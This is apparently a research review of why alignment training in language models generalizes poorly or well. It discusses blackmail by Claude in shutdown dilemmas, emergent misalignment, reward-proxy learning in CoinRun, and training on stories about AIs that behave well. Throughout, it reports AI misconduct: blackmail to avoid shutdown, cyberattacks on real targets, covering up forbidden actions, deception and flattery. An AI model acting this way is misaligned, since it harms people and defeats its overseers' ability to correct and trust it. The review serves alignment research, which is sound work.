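In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December 2026 post, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey also mentions recent misconduct by Claude and other systems, including cyberattacks on real targets and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

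Lindsey's assessment is a general one in a post about research plans, whereas Kutasov and colleagues compare particular datasets, and the two are compatible. *Teaching Claude Why* also contains examples of poor generalization, and its authors believe that the original blackmail was one of them. Nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of ordinary conversations, and the good behavior it taught didn't carry over well to settings where the model could act. Anthropic has applied the newer methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, and Lindsey's assessment suggests that they haven't solved the problem. But the post doesn't say that the misconduct involved models trained with these methods, so it isn't direct evidence against the methods.

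Training to reduce specific failures can also improve behavior more broadly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The agents could check their progress on several public benchmarks at once. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and in audits with longer conversations, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

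This need not contradict the finding that training on dilemmas didn't help in the audit, because the two studies tested different amounts of generalization. A method that reduces deception on several benchmarks only has to carry over to other tests of deception, while Kutasov and colleagues wanted training on a few kinds of dilemma to improve conduct in general. Using several benchmarks may also have helped, as random coin positions did in CoinRun, because a quirk that raises the score on one benchmark may not raise it on the others.

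### Simplicity, familiarity or data?

Of the possible causes of these differences, the choice of data has the most direct support, because several experiments changed only the data. Moving 2 percent of the coins changed what an agent pursued, and replacing bad answers with good ones nearly eliminated emergent misalignment. More varied data can help even when the variety is irrelevant to the task. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools and more varied background instructions to some training conversations. The model's conduct in the test dilemmas improved faster, although the tools were never useful for the task.

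Identifying which feature of the data matters is much harder. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits in Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a fictional dilemma. Gemini had largely picked these up from a teacher model that wrote the answers in its fine-tuning data. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both traits, but deleting the same prompts did not. If those examples had been the only source of the traits, deleting them should have worked too. The traits were probably present throughout the teacher's answers, too faintly for a filter to catch, and answers from a different teacher counteracted them. Engels and Nanda still don't know which examples, or which properties of them, are responsible.

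Many rules fit any set of examples, so the training examples alone can't explain how a model's values carry over to new situations. What the model became familiar with in pretraining may also matter. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what its original training text would lead it to expect. A prompt about an AI that is about to be shut down reads like the opening of a dramatic story, and in many such stories the AI behaves badly. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on the same dilemma with different names for the AI, and it misbehaved much less when the name was Claude. Its safety training had apparently tied good behavior partly to the name.

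They also tried to change what was familiar to the model by training it on invented stories in which an AI behaves well, before fine-tuning it on ordinary conversations. None of the stories was about blackmail or aimed at the test dilemmas, but misbehavior in the dilemmas fell significantly. With a large set of such stories and of documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The drop in misbehavior is the best evidence that familiarity matters, because the fine-tuning was the same with and without the stories. But the stories may also have taught good conduct directly, so the drop doesn't prove that the original misbehavior came from science fiction.

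For emergent misalignment, the link to pretraining is weaker. Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with their versions from before any safety training, to see whether the same questions led to harmful answers in both. On the two larger sets of questions, the average correlation was about 0.3, so the earlier model's scores account for roughly 9 percent of the variation between questions. The researchers also note that different bad datasets don't produce nearly the same pattern of harm, as they would if the earlier model determined everything.

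Familiarity can't explain the CoinRun result, because the agent had no pretraining. A simple proxy and unvaried data are enough to explain it. But Langosco and colleagues took the fact that the agent learned to run right as evidence that this was easier to learn. An independent measure of difficulty, like the one Marty and colleagues used for color and shape, would be more convincing.

In language models, simplicity and familiarity are hard to tell apart, because a rule takes few bits to specify if the model already represents it. A reckless adviser is a familiar kind of character, while an adviser who is reckless only about money is rarer and more complicated, so recklessness should spread under either explanation. Researchers could separate the two explanations by pretraining models on different text, fine-tuning them on the same narrow examples, and measuring how easily each model learns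 the general and the narrow rule. None of these studies did this. Domingues and colleagues describe the same difficulty among theories of emergent misalignment. The proposed causes are a hidden bad character, the intentions implied by the data, and the training process, and each theory rests on experiments with different models and data.

Bad behavior also seems to generalize more easily than good behavior, and any explanation has to account for this. A few thousand examples of bad financial advice can make a model misbehave on many subjects, but about 10,000 examples of good behavior in dilemmas barely changed Claude's behavior even in similar dilemmas. This may be because bad examples conflict with almost everything a well-behaved model would do, so a change of character is the easiest way to fit them. A model that already behaves well in most situations can fit good examples with hardly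 any change. If so, including explanations in the training data might help because a model can't reproduce them without representing the reasons for the behavior. That would fit the results for Claude, but nobody has tested it, and the studies used different models and measures of misbehavior.
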